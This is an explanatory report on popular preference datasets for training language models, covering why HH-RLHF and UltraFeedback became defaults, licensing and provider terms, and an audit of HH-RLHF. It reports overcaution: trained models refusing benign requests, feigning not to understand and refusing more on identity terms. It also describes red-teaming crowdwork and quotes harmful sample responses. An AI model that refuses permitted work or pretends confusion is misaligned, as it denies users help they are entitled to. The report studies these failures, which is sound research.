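The AI company Thinking Machines provides three ready-made preference datasets with its training service, Tinker: Anthropic's, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3. Users can add others by writing some code. Thinking Machines' *RLHF worked example* trains its preference model on Anthropic's data.

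These defaults show which datasets are easiest to use, but not how many researchers chose them for that reason. The libraries' developers may have picked UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF because they were already popular, and their use as defaults probably added to that popularity.

### Small enough for a university

Both datasets also suit a modest computing budget. Tunstall and colleagues report that training typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price given for a newer chip in the podcast conversation with Lambert, a run would cost about $64 to $128. Lambert estimated that DPO for Tülu 3 took 6 to 12 hours on 16 to 32 GPUs, or roughly $190 to $770 at the same price. The $500,000 human-data contract would pay for about 650 runs at the top of that range.

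The size of HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback made them practical, but it doesn't explain why researchers chose them over other datasets. Some datasets are much larger. Stack Exchange Preference is about 175 times the size of the training data that Zephyr took from UltraFeedback, and if training time grew in proportion, training on all of it would take two to four weeks instead of two to four hours. But researchers could train on a sample of it, and several less popular datasets are as small as UltraFeedback.

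Researchers with little hardware sometimes shrink the data further. In *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang kept only the last 300 characters of each conversation to save GPU memory, which removed the entire prompt whenever the response was longer than that.

### The case for a shared yardstick

A shared dataset helps researchers tell whether a method got better results because it is better or because its data was easier. This matters most when a team proposes a new method, because the team might otherwise have picked data that happened to suit the method.

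Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *DRIFT*. Their method takes real conversations in which a user was dissatisfied with a reply, and uses that reply as the rejected response and a new reply from the model in training as the chosen one. They compared it with SPIN, an older method that needs good responses to imitate. After two rounds of training on about 4,000 real examples, DRIFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 37.7% to 43.8%, while SPIN lowered it to 20.6%.

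The data may have favored DRIFT, since the conversations contained more than twice as many dissatisfied users as satisfied ones. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran the comparison on UltraFeedback, "for completeness and comparability with prior self-improvement work". They said this ensured a fair comparison with SPIN and another rival on commonly used data.

A shared dataset also makes it easier to notice a weak comparison. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public model that others had trained on HH-RLHF with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, but could not get it to outperform the base Pythia model. Their own model had learned from the same dataset, so the data was unlikely to be the cause. They instead used a stronger substitute for PPO, which generates 128 responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

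Some questions require data that other researchers already accept. Afzali and colleagues argue that a very small language model, after learning from some human labels, can label the remaining pairs well enough to replace people. To test this against human labels, they used HH-RLHF, which they call "a standard benchmark for alignment research", and followed the setup of a 2025 paper by Tao and Li, whose method they wanted to improve on. If they had collected their own labels, a reader might have suspected that the human annotators were unusually careless, whereas other people have had years to find the flaws in a familiar dataset.

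In practice, papers that name the same dataset may use quite different data:

| Work | What it used from HH-RLHF |
|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | About 170,000 conversations, with tests on single-turn prompts only |
| *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* | A cleaned copy with about 112,000 training pairs |
| Afzali and colleagues | 70,781 training pairs, after removing the longer ones |
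| Jiang | 600 pairs, with each conversation cut to its last 300 characters |

The judges also differ. Rafailov's team used GPT-4 to compare answers with the dataset's chosen responses, while Afzali's team used a reward model to compare answers with those from an earlier version of the same model. The two papers' win rates are therefore not comparable. The shared dataset helps mainly when a team reruns the older methods under its own conditions, as Wang's team did.

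Even a perfect comparison on one dataset may not hold on others. Suppose that method A's advantage over method B varies between datasets with a standard deviation of $\sigma_d$, and that each experiment adds random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. If $n$ teams compare A and B and average their results, the typical error in their estimate of A's general advantage is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_d^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}} \quad \text{(all on one dataset)}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2}{n}} \quad \text{(each on a different dataset)}$$

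If both standard deviations are 2 points and there are ten teams, the error is about 2.1 points with one dataset and 0.9 with ten. More experiments on the one dataset could not bring the error below 2 points, because they would all share its peculiarities. The benefit of using more datasets depends on $\sigma_d$, which researchers can estimate only by repeating comparisons on several datasets.

A standard dataset can also lack the kind of data a method was designed to use. UltraFeedback has no responses that users complained about, so Wang and colleagues had to use its ordinary rejected responses instead. Their UltraFeedback test is easier to compare with earlier work, but it provides little evidence about the value of learning from real complaints.

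Holding the data fixed may even lead researchers to focus on the less important question of which algorithm to use. Lambert estimated that replacing DPO with PPO had improved the Tülu models by about 1%, while better data and procedures between Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 had improved them by about 14%. These are rough figures from one project, recalled in conversation. Geng and Lambert also say that researchers usually study preference training in isolation, while developers use it as one stage of a longer process. They describe one model that was worse than another before DPO but much better afterwards. Researchers who used only one starting model and one dataset would not have seen this.

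## How do licences and model terms of use affect the choice?

Permissive licences helped HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback spread, but they don't explain why researchers preferred these two to other datasets with equally permissive licences. Both carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, modify and sell them. UltraFeedback also contains scores from GPT-4, and OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Researchers adopted the dataset anyway. The ban may have encouraged them to reuse UltraFeedback, because downloading someone else's GPT-4 scores is probably safer legally than buying new ones.

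### Three sources of permission

Anyone who trains on a preference dataset may need permission from up to three sources:

- **The people who assembled the dataset.** Their licence sets out what others may do with it.
- **The owners of the prompts.** Many datasets take prompts from older collections that have licences of their own. The makers of the new dataset cannot grant rights that they never had.
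- **The companies behind the models.** A provider's terms of use are a contract with its users, and they may restrict what users do with a model's output. That output includes scores as well as written responses.

A preference dataset's licence can conflict with the terms covering its prompts and model-written answers. Suppose a team takes a question from a collection that forbids commercial use, has GPT-4 write and score two answers, and publishes the pair under the MIT licence. A company that read only the MIT licence would think it could train a commercial chatbot on the pair, but the collection's owner and OpenAI might both object.

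| Dataset | Licence | Who wrote the responses? | Who judged them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | MIT | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers |
| Open Assistant | Apache 2.0 | Volunteers | Volunteers |
| HelpSteer (first version) | CC-BY-4.0 | An NVIDIA model | Paid annotators |
| UltraFeedback | MIT | 17 models, including GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | CC-BY-4.0 for prompts, non-commercial for responses | Models from many developers | Website visitors |

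These are the licences usually reported for the five datasets, but labels can change or be wrong, so a developer should confirm them on each dataset's own page. Apache 2.0 is about as permissive as MIT, and CC-BY-4.0 allows any use that credits the source. The Chatbot Arena data is harder for a company to use, because the non-commercial licence on the responses effectively covers the whole pair.

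Licensing is simpler for HH-RLHF because Anthropic controlled both the models and the dataset. Open Assistant, a 2023 project in which volunteers wrote and ranked replies, involves no model provider.

### How reliable are the labels?

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited the licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections. Annotators gathered every licence reported for each dataset on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, then looked for one that the dataset's creators had attached to the data itself, since a licence in a code repository may cover only the code. They recorded whether each licence allowed commercial use, required credit, or required derived datasets to carry the same terms. When a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

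More than 70% of the datasets had no licence specified on the hosting sites. The annotators reduced this to 30%, so over half of the missing licences existed but had not been recorded where users would look. On Hugging Face, 66% of the licences examined were in the wrong category of use, often one more permissive than the authors had intended.

A wrong licence label can lead a developer to train a commercial product on data meant only for research. A model's licence can also conflict with the terms of use of another model whose output it was trained on. Mahari and colleagues give the example of WizardCoder, a programming model. Its developers licensed it for commercial use, although they had trained it on OpenAI output and OpenAI's terms appeared to rule this out.

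These rates may not hold for preference data. Five large collections, mostly of conventional language tasks and code edits, supply 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets, or 92%. Collections that rank responses, such as HH-RLHF and SHP, supply only 37, or 2%. The audit also accepted licences on the assumption that dataset authors owned rights in their data, which is doubtful when most of the text came from someone else or from a model.

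### What model providers forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict the use of their models to build competitors, but the wording differs:

- **OpenAI, for individuals.** OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective January 1, 2026, forbid users to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI".
- **OpenAI, for businesses and developers.** The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", with two exceptions. An updated agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to such documents.
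- **Anthropic, for businesses and developers.** Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Customers also may not support anyone else's attempt to do so. ConductAtlas dates these terms to June 17, 2025.
- **Anthropic, for individuals.** Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8, 2025, forbid the development of competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models".
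- **Google, for developers.** Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective March 23, 2026, developers may not "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services".

OpenAI's ban predates UltraFeedback's popularity. Its business terms had nearly the same clause in August 2023, the year the dataset appeared (OpenAI, 2023). Google's terms were stricter at first. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred customers from using the covered services to develop any machine learning models, competing or not. By 2024, its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) limited the ban to competing models. They also forbade attempts to extract or replicate the underlying models, and the 2026 version extends this to any component of the services, including the underlying data.

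One of OpenAI's two exceptions lets customers use output to develop models that mainly classify or organize data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models. A reward model arguably qualifies because it sorts better responses from worse ones. If so, a customer could train one on GPT-4's scores and keep it in-house. The exception would not cover DPO, which uses the same scores to train a chatbot directly. But a customer could use the in-house reward model to train a competing chatbot, which would pass on GPT-4's preferences in much the same way. The agreement doesn't make clear whether that counts as using the output.

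OpenAI's agreement also does not define "compete". A company selling a general chatbot clearly competes with OpenAI, but it is less clear whether a university does so by publishing a free 7-billion-parameter model that some people might use instead of ChatGPT.

These clauses have featured in public disputes. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on output from OpenAI's models. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API because it believed OpenAI had breached its terms on competition. Cutting off access is the easiest remedy for a provider because it doesn't require going to court.

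### Could a provider enforce the ban?

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that restrictions in AI terms of use may be hard to enforce under US law. They first note that a copyright licence normally permits something the owner could otherwise prevent, such as copying a book. But model-generated text is largely not copyrightable, so the provider may have nothing to license. OpenAI's terms add to the difficulty because they assign any rights the company has in the output to the customer.

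A provider could instead sue for breach of contract. Contract claims fall under state law, but federal copyright law can override, or preempt, a state claim that would create something like a copyright. Henderson and Lemley note that courts in some jurisdictions will not enforce a contract term that forbids copying material that copyright does not protect. They expect federal laws against computer hacking and breaking digital locks to give providers little help. They also think bans on competition are likely to be harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses, because antitrust law and other rules that protect competition may count against them.

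Even an enforceable contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts GPT-4's answers online and a stranger trains a model on them, the stranger has made no promise to OpenAI. For public datasets, this is the most important part of the argument, because most people who use UltraFeedback had no part in generating it. It is also stronger than the preemption argument, whose success depends on which court hears the case.

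The literal wording of OpenAI's services agreement may protect even a downloader who has an OpenAI account. The agreement defines output as what the service returns in response to the customer's own input, and excludes responses generated for other users. On that reading, the scores in UltraFeedback are the output of the team that requested them, and another customer who trains on them has not broken the ban. An arbitrator might read the agreement differently, but OpenAI would have to explain why its own definition should not apply.

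Henderson and Lemley found that, up to 2024, no model provider had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms, though providers had suspended some accounts. A provider might avoid a lawsuit because it expects to lose, but it might also want to avoid publicity or have trouble proving where a rival's training data came from, so the lack of lawsuits is limited evidence that the terms are unenforceable. Henderson and Lemley consider cost a poor explanation, since the companies involved are among the largest in the world.

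Courts may not settle the question soon, because OpenAI and Anthropic both send most contract disputes to private arbitration. Irish law governs their contracts with business customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so an argument based on US preemption might not help a laboratory in Paris.

A customer who breaks the terms directly still faces some risk:

- **Loss of access.** Both companies may suspend a customer who breaks their rules. A research group that uses a provider's model as its judge would lose its means of evaluation as well as its source of labels.
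- **A court order.** Both contracts leave room for one. OpenAI's arbitration clause makes an exception for orders to stop unauthorized use of its services.
- **Damages.** OpenAI's 2025 agreement allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions, but generally caps the total at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct, so it might not protect a company that knowingly trained a competitor.

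Henderson and Lemley see good reasons for many of these terms to be unenforceable. They argue that the terms discourage honest research, limit competition and give companies something like a copyright in material that nobody should own. They accept that providers would then have fewer ways to prevent harmful uses, and propose that legislators restrict those uses directly.

Their reasoning also weakens dataset licences. If nobody owns the copyright in a model's responses, a non-commercial licence on them may be no more enforceable than OpenAI's ban. Users would also hardly need the permission that UltraFeedback's MIT licence gives them to use its responses and scores. However, a long and original prompt written by a person could qualify for copyright, so human-written prompts may have the strongest copyright claim of any part of a dataset, even though they get the least legal attention.

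### UltraFeedback in a university and in a company

UltraFeedback's MIT licence allows a university laboratory to train a language model on the dataset with DPO and publish the result. The legal status of the prompts is less certain, because Cui and colleagues took them from existing collections, including ShareGPT, which consists of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share. Some owners of the prompts may not have agreed to their reuse, despite the MIT licence, but a laboratory that isn't selling anything is an unlikely target for a lawsuit.

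OpenAI's terms are unlikely to stop the laboratory either. The laboratory did not itself use GPT-4 to generate the scores, and its model might not compete with OpenAI's products. If it has no OpenAI account, it has made no agreement with OpenAI.

If the laboratory decides to make a better version of UltraFeedback with new GPT-4 scores, it then becomes the customer and the scores are its own output, so the ban applies to it directly. A university account would not necessarily help, since OpenAI's education terms contain the same ban. The laboratory could still argue that its model does not compete, but the terms do not define what counts as competing.

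The terms therefore favor old data over new data made in the same way. I know of no study that measures how many researchers changed their plans for this reason.

 

A team can also avoid the problem by choosing a judge with downloadable weights and a permissive licence, as researchers who use Qwen models often do. The incentive is therefore weaker now than in 2023, when no open model performed nearly as well as GPT-4.

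A company that sells a chatbot trained on UltraFeedback faces more risk. The dataset's MIT licence allows commercial use, but if some of the prompts come from a collection with a non-commercial licence, the strictest-licence rule that Mahari and colleagues used would exclude them. The company's product also plainly competes with OpenAI's. If the company only downloaded the scores, it can argue that it never agreed to OpenAI's ban on training competing models, or that the scores are not output it generated. But if it depends on OpenAI for other work, a suspended account could cost it more than the dataset was worth.

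A cautious company might therefore pay for human labels, although vendors' contracts often prevent it from publishing them. It could instead use only public datasets that people labelled.

### How much does licensing explain?

When NVIDIA's researchers introduced HelpSteer2 in 2024, they noted that preference data derived from proprietary models such as GPT-4 comes with restrictions on commercial use. They had people label the responses and released the dataset under CC-BY-4.0, so that companies as well as universities could train on it. Human labelling avoids OpenAI's terms at the judging stage, but a dataset's makers must still check the terms of the models that write the responses.

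A developer that follows the strictest reading of OpenAI's terms and avoids GPT-4's labels can become more dependent on HH-RLHF. Removing the datasets that GPT-4 labelled from the RLHFlow mixture would leave about 273,000 of its 796,000 pairs, and the share from HH-RLHF would rise from 14.5% to 42%. The effective number of sources would fall from 3.8 to 3.1.

Popularity can also make a dataset seem legally safer. Practitioners told Mahari and colleagues that when they judge legal risk, they consider the licence, where the data came from, who made it, and whether other developers already use it. A lawyer may reasonably feel more comfortable with a dataset that hundreds of others have used without being sued. But this favors HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback over a new dataset with a clearer licence.

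Download counts suggest that licensing is a minor factor in the choice between permissive datasets. The audit's figures, from September 2023, give monthly downloads from Hugging Face for five collections that rank responses:

| Collection | Monthly downloads |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 82,000 |
| OpenAI's summary comparisons | 14,000 |
| SHP | 4,000 |
| HC3 (answers from people and ChatGPT) | 2,000 |
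| WebGPT comparisons | 1,000 |

HH-RLHF accounts for about 80% of these downloads. Open Assistant had 14,000. The audit classes it as a conversation dataset, although volunteers also ranked the replies. Its licence is about as permissive as HH-RLHF's and it involves no model provider, so licensing cannot explain why HH-RLHF had almost six times as many downloads. Size and timing are better explanations, since Open Assistant had only about 10,000 conversations and appeared a year later. The counts are rough, because one automated system can download a dataset many times. Dolly, with only 15,000 instructions, had more than 10 million downloads a month.

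UltraFeedback is stronger evidence against licensing as a main cause. OpenAI's ban was already in force when the dataset appeared, yet Hugging Face, a company, trained Zephyr on it and later used it in the examples for its training library. If researchers had treated the ban as a serious obstacle, HelpSteer would have had a large advantage from 2023 onwards. The MIT label probably did help UltraFeedback, because a non-commercial licence would have discouraged companies from building it into their software. The effect on companies that sell models is harder to judge, because they rarely disclose their preference data and there would be no public record of a dataset their lawyers rejected.

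## How was HH-RLHF made, and what is in it?

HH-RLHF's licence lets anyone use it, but the harmless part, about a quarter of the dataset, is easy to misuse. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into bad behavior and picked the more harmful of its two responses. The "chosen" response is the other one, which only seemed less harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled a sample of these chosen responses and found only 11.8% acceptable. Small models that they trained on the whole dataset refused many innocent requests, often by claiming not to understand them.

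### The crowdworkers and their instructions

Bai and colleagues hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and Upwork, where workers can charge by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers lived in the United States and held the site's "master" qualification. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of that group's data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept the people who wrote well and varied their topics. Together with the Upwork workers, they formed a core group of about 30. A larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers mainly did red-teaming, or trying to provoke harmful responses. In a survey, 68% of the 28 core workers who replied and 82% of the 115 others described themselves as white. The dataset therefore depends heavily on the tastes of a small and fairly uniform group.

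The researchers did not select workers by the quality of their choices. They guessed that good writers would also be good judges, and hoped that varied data and judges would make up for individual mistakes. When they later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 pairs, the two agreed only about 63% of the time. They called this poor, though they suspected that the sample was harder than the rest of the data. Some of the disagreement may not be error, because the researchers had to guess what the worker who wrote the request wanted from the answer.

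For the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more "helpful and honest" response. The instructions told them to distrust web links, since the model had no internet access and often produced fake ones. In one example, a user asked for the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. An exact figure of $317 was a "terrible response", because the model had no way to look it up. A good response explained this and gave a rough estimate. Workers still often preferred responses with links that did not work.

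Workers did the red-teaming under instructions headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". Their task was to get "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" responses, but they decided for themselves what counted as harmful. Core workers received some further tips on Slack, such as treating confident factual errors as harmful.

### Two tasks that pull in opposite directions

At each turn, the worker saw two responses, picked one and continued the conversation from it. In the helpfulness task, this moved conversations towards better answers. In red-teaming, workers picked the more harmful response, so conversations tended to get worse. In the published red-teaming pairs, the response the worker did not pick is labelled "chosen".

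Nearly all the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters, but the models improved during the project:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness pairs | Red-teaming pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A model with no training on human preferences | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with a reward model selecting from several responses (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF and updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

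The model with no preference training had instead been trained to respond as if its prompt always began with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. It supplied about 95% of the red-teaming pairs but 37% of the helpfulness pairs. The harmless part therefore mostly records how the weakest of these models responded when people tried to make it misbehave.

The published dataset has 124,503 helpful pairs and 44,849 harmless ones across its training and test sets. The pairs are not all independent. A typical conversation supplied about four pairs, so the roughly 169,000 pairs probably come from a little over 40,000 conversations.

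In the last phase, Upwork workers could edit a response, and the dataset treats the edited version as better than the original. Pukdee and colleagues showed that the Bradley-Terry formula can fail in this situation. Such pairs make up less than 10% of the last phase, or at most about 2,200 pairs.

Workers rated how strongly they preferred one response to the other, but Bai and colleagues kept only which response they preferred. Even the ratings would not have shown whether either response was good.

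### What the audit found

Chehbouni and colleagues first looked at what workers had written. Conversations in the helpful part are often about cooking, history or holidays. The researchers used a program to group the red-teaming prompts by similarity into ten clusters, which they named after subjects such as theft, drugs, violence, privacy and racist language. They called one cluster "irrelevant" because its prompts would not lead a model to say anything harmful. One worker asked whether time flows only forward, and another what the model would write in alphabet soup. Nothing in the dataset distinguishes these prompts from requests for help with violent crimes, so a training method gives them all the same weight.

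They then judged the chosen responses themselves. After reading 400 conversations to settle on categories, they labelled a random 10% of the harmless part, about 4,200 conversations:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable: the assistant refuses for safety reasons or explains the problem | 11.8% | A user insults old people, and the assistant calls this unfair and offers to talk about it |
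| Unhelpful: the assistant produces nonsense, repeats the request or fails to understand it | 44.5% | Asked for a list of perverse words, the assistant outputs a placeholder: "<one of the words from the list>" |
| Harmful: the assistant goes along with the request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% | Asked how to pay an immigrant illegally, the assistant suggests where to buy a slave |

If the shares hold for all 42,537 training pairs in the harmless part, the chosen response would be acceptable in about 5,000 of them, or roughly 3% of the full training set. It would be unhelpful in about 18,900 and harmful in about 18,600.

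With 4,200 labels, sampling error is only about one percentage point for the acceptable share and somewhat more for the others. Judgment is a bigger source of uncertainty. The paper's own authors did the labelling, with one person per conversation. When they labelled 400 conversations twice, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50. Given how common each category was, this implies that the two labels matched about 70% of the time. The totals were much more stable, with 54 acceptable conversations in one round and 60 in the other. The label on any one conversation is therefore unreliable, but the finding that acceptable responses are a small minority is fairly secure.

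The harmful share is harder to interpret. Red-teamers steered each conversation towards harm, so a chosen response late in a conversation often follows earlier ones that a worker picked for being bad. Chehbouni and colleagues describe their labels as applying sometimes to the response and sometimes to the conversation. If the earlier turns influenced the labels, the 43.7% partly reflects this steering.

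### How a choice between bad responses produces these figures

Workers may have labelled most of these chosen responses correctly. In one conversation, a user posing as a detective wants to frame someone for murder and suggests a homeless man who is already in jail. One response proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing too. The other asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to choose instead. A worker judged the false accusation more harmful, so the dataset labels the question about homeless friends as the "harmless" response. That judgement is defensible, but neither response is one a model should imitate.

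A simple calculation shows how bad the model's responses must have been. Suppose that a fraction $h$ of them were harmful, that the two responses in a pair were independent, and that workers always identified the more harmful one. The chosen response would then be harmful only if both were, which has probability $h^2$. Setting this equal to the share in the audit gives

$$h^2 = 0.437, \qquad h \approx 0.66$$

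If the two responses to a prompt were independent of each other, about 66% of all responses would have been harmful. The two usually resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower. It would be 44% if they were always both harmful or both harmless. Any figure from 44% to 66% is believable for a model with no preference training whose users were trying to make it misbehave.

The unhelpful responses stem instead from the labeling question. Workers had to say which response was more harmful, which gave them no reason to prefer a thoughtful refusal to gibberish. By that standard, gibberish is always better than a harmful response. A model can therefore do well on these pairs by failing to answer.

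Other datasets of relative choices have the same problem. In BeaverTails, which was built partly from Anthropic's data, annotators judged 45% of the preferred responses harmful. Because they labeled each response as safe or unsafe, a developer can remove pairs in which both are unsafe. HH-RLHF has no such labels, so a developer would have to add them before doing the same.

### What small models learned from it

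To find out how these pairs affect a model, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, old ones: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. Newer models might already have had safety training, which would have hidden the effect of HH-RLHF. They trained each model on three versions of the data:

- the helpful part alone, with 118,263 pairs
- the full dataset, with 160,800 pairs
- a filtered version with 154,076 pairs, which left out every prompt containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim", "Hispanic" or "young"

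They used the same procedure as Rafailov and colleagues, training each model on the chosen responses first and then applying DPO. For the test they used XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that contain alarming words or mention sensitive subjects. Each model answered every prompt 25 times. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry". The table gives the percentage of answers that it counted:

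| Model | Safe prompts: helpful only | Safe: full | Safe: filtered | Unsafe prompts: helpful only | Unsafe: full | Unsafe: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1 | 33.7 | 23.2 | 0.08 | 61.2 | 49.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.08 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 1.4 | 44.2 | 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 | 26.0 | 21.4 | 1.0 | 62.5 | 59.3 |

Adding the harmless part made all three models refuse far more often. They learned to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones to some extent, refusing the unsafe ones about two to three times as often. But GPT-2 large still refused a third of the safe prompts.

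Many of these refusals look like the unhelpful responses in the dataset. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full dataset replied that it was sorry and did not understand the question. The version trained on only the helpful part gave an answer, though not a very good one. GPT-2 large used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part. Both versions started from the same model, so the harmless part almost certainly caused the difference.

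The first training step probably contributed, because training on the chosen responses alone teaches the model to imitate all of them, including the nonsense and the advice on buying slaves, whereas DPO can make a bad chosen response less likely. The experiment did not test the two steps separately, so its results cannot show how much each one mattered.

Counting phrases is a crude way to find refusals. A program that looks for "I'm sorry" can count a sympathetic and useful answer as a refusal, or miss a refusal that is worded differently. It also cannot distinguish a refusal based on the danger of a request from a claim of confusion. When asked how to liquidate a group of people, GPT-2 large generated a reply saying it did not understand and requesting more context. This reply counts as a success on an unsafe prompt, but it is weak evidence that the model had learned anything about safety.

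A separate test suggests that the harmless part had some of its intended effect. Chehbouni and colleagues gave the models the beginnings of toxic passages and had them write 25 continuations of each. For GPT-2 large, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 54% after training on the helpful part and 16% after training on the full dataset. The other two models improved less, from 60–65% to 44–49%.

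All three models are tiny by current standards, so these refusal rates are weak evidence of what a large modern model would do after the same training. But larger models can have the same underlying problem. In Bai and colleagues' published samples, their 52-billion-parameter assistant answered an intrusive sexual question with "I'm sorry, I don't understand your query."

### Identity terms

Among words for groups of people, "old", "young" and "American" are relatively more common in the helpful prompts, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" are relatively more common in the harmless ones. A model could therefore learn to treat some of these words as signs of a dangerous request.

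Chehbouni and colleagues tested this by inserting each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe prompts from XSTest. GPT-2 large, trained on the full data, refused 92% of the time with "African American" and 88% with "Hispanic", but 30% with "young" and 20% with "older". These prompts are nonsense questions about discrimination, so "I don't understand" may sometimes be a reasonable answer. That could inflate all the rates, but it would not explain the gap between groups, because the rest of the wording was the same.

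The filtered dataset tested whether the identity terms in the training data caused these refusals. Models trained on it refused safe prompts less often for almost every term, which supports that explanation. On XSTest as a whole, GPT-2 large's refusal rate fell by 10.5 points on safe prompts but also by 12 points on unsafe ones, so the model became more willing to answer rather than better at telling the two apart. Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts.

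The filter removed about 6,700 pairs, or 4% of the training data. Chehbouni's team did not train a model on data with the same number of pairs removed at random, so some of the change could come from having fewer red-teaming examples. They also say they do not intend the filtered version as an improved dataset. A model trained without these words cannot learn good answers to questions about the people they describe.

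### Is the conflict in the goals or in the data?

Bai and colleagues noticed excessive caution in their models before anyone else trained on the data. Early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any unhappiness. They reasoned that a model can get a very good harmlessness score with a reply like "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than being helpful. Training soon pushed harmlessness scores to the top of the range found in the data, while helpfulness scores still had room to improve.

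Anthropic wanted a model that would behave like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. The red-teaming data had few examples of this because workers always continued the conversation from the more harmful response. After the first turn, models could learn from the data what to avoid, but not a sophisticated way to respond. *Constitutional AI* similarly attributes the assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers having rewarded it.

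Separating the two tasks may have made things worse. Helpful prompts and red-teaming prompts differ so much that a reward model can classify a prompt by type and apply a different rule to each type. Bai and colleagues suggested that their reward models might be doing this. It would also explain the results for identity terms, since a group's name is an easy clue to which part of the dataset a prompt came from.

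The conflict reduced accuracy less in larger models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest reward model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% for the largest (52 billion). Chehbouni and colleagues' three models are at the small end of this range, so their results probably overstate how severe the conflict would be in a larger model.

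Some conflict would remain with any data, but refusing to explain how to end a contract protects nobody. The evidence supports Chehbouni and colleagues' view that the dataset made the trade-off look worse than it needs to be, though it does not show by how much. To measure that, someone would need to collect the red-teaming data again with workers choosing the best response, then train the same models on both versions. Collecting the data this way would be difficult. In an early trial, Bai's workers sometimes got confused when they had to provoke harmful behavior and also pick the least harmful response, which led to errors in the data.

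### In defence of the dataset

Bai and colleagues, who built HH-RLHF, disclosed most of these problems. They said they were testing training techniques, not defining "helpful" or "harmless". They let workers pick the more harmful response because this suited their other research on red-teaming, and they advised anyone training a harmless model to have workers pick the less harmful one instead. They also released their data, and complained that few other alignment researchers did so. In 2022, it was reasonable to publish a record of relative choices between the responses that models could then produce.

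The labels also contain real information. A reward model trained on them chose correctly 86% of the time on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where other researchers had reported an average human score of 75%. Anthropic wrote that test too, so it is not fully independent. The reward model's most confident mistakes were all about honesty. In the worst one, it scored a polished but inaccurate account of US presidential elections far above an admission of ignorance.

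### What a method paper inherits

How the pairs in HH-RLHF were made matters when researchers take a better fit to the preferences to mean a better assistant. On the harmless part, a method that learns the preferences more faithfully may produce a model that more often pretends not to understand. The history of the pairs matters less when researchers only compare how closely optimization methods fit the choices, because a choice between two bad responses is as valid for that purpose as any other.

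How much this matters depends on how a paper uses the data:

- Training on the chosen responses is the riskiest use. Going by the audit, about 12% of the chosen responses in the full training set are harmful, and another 12% are unhelpful replies to red-teaming. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of chosen responses largely determines how well DPO works, so these are the responses where poor quality does most damage.
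- Some papers measure how often a new model's answers beat the dataset's chosen responses. On a red-teaming prompt the opponent may be a placeholder or a piece of criminal advice, and beating it proves little.
- Using only the helpful part, as the RLHFlow mixture does, avoids the reversed choices and most of the feigned confusion. The paper still inherits workers who seldom checked facts, and some doubtful labels. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), human annotators judged 47 of 100 helpful pairs to be mislabelled, though an algorithm had picked out those pairs as suspicious.

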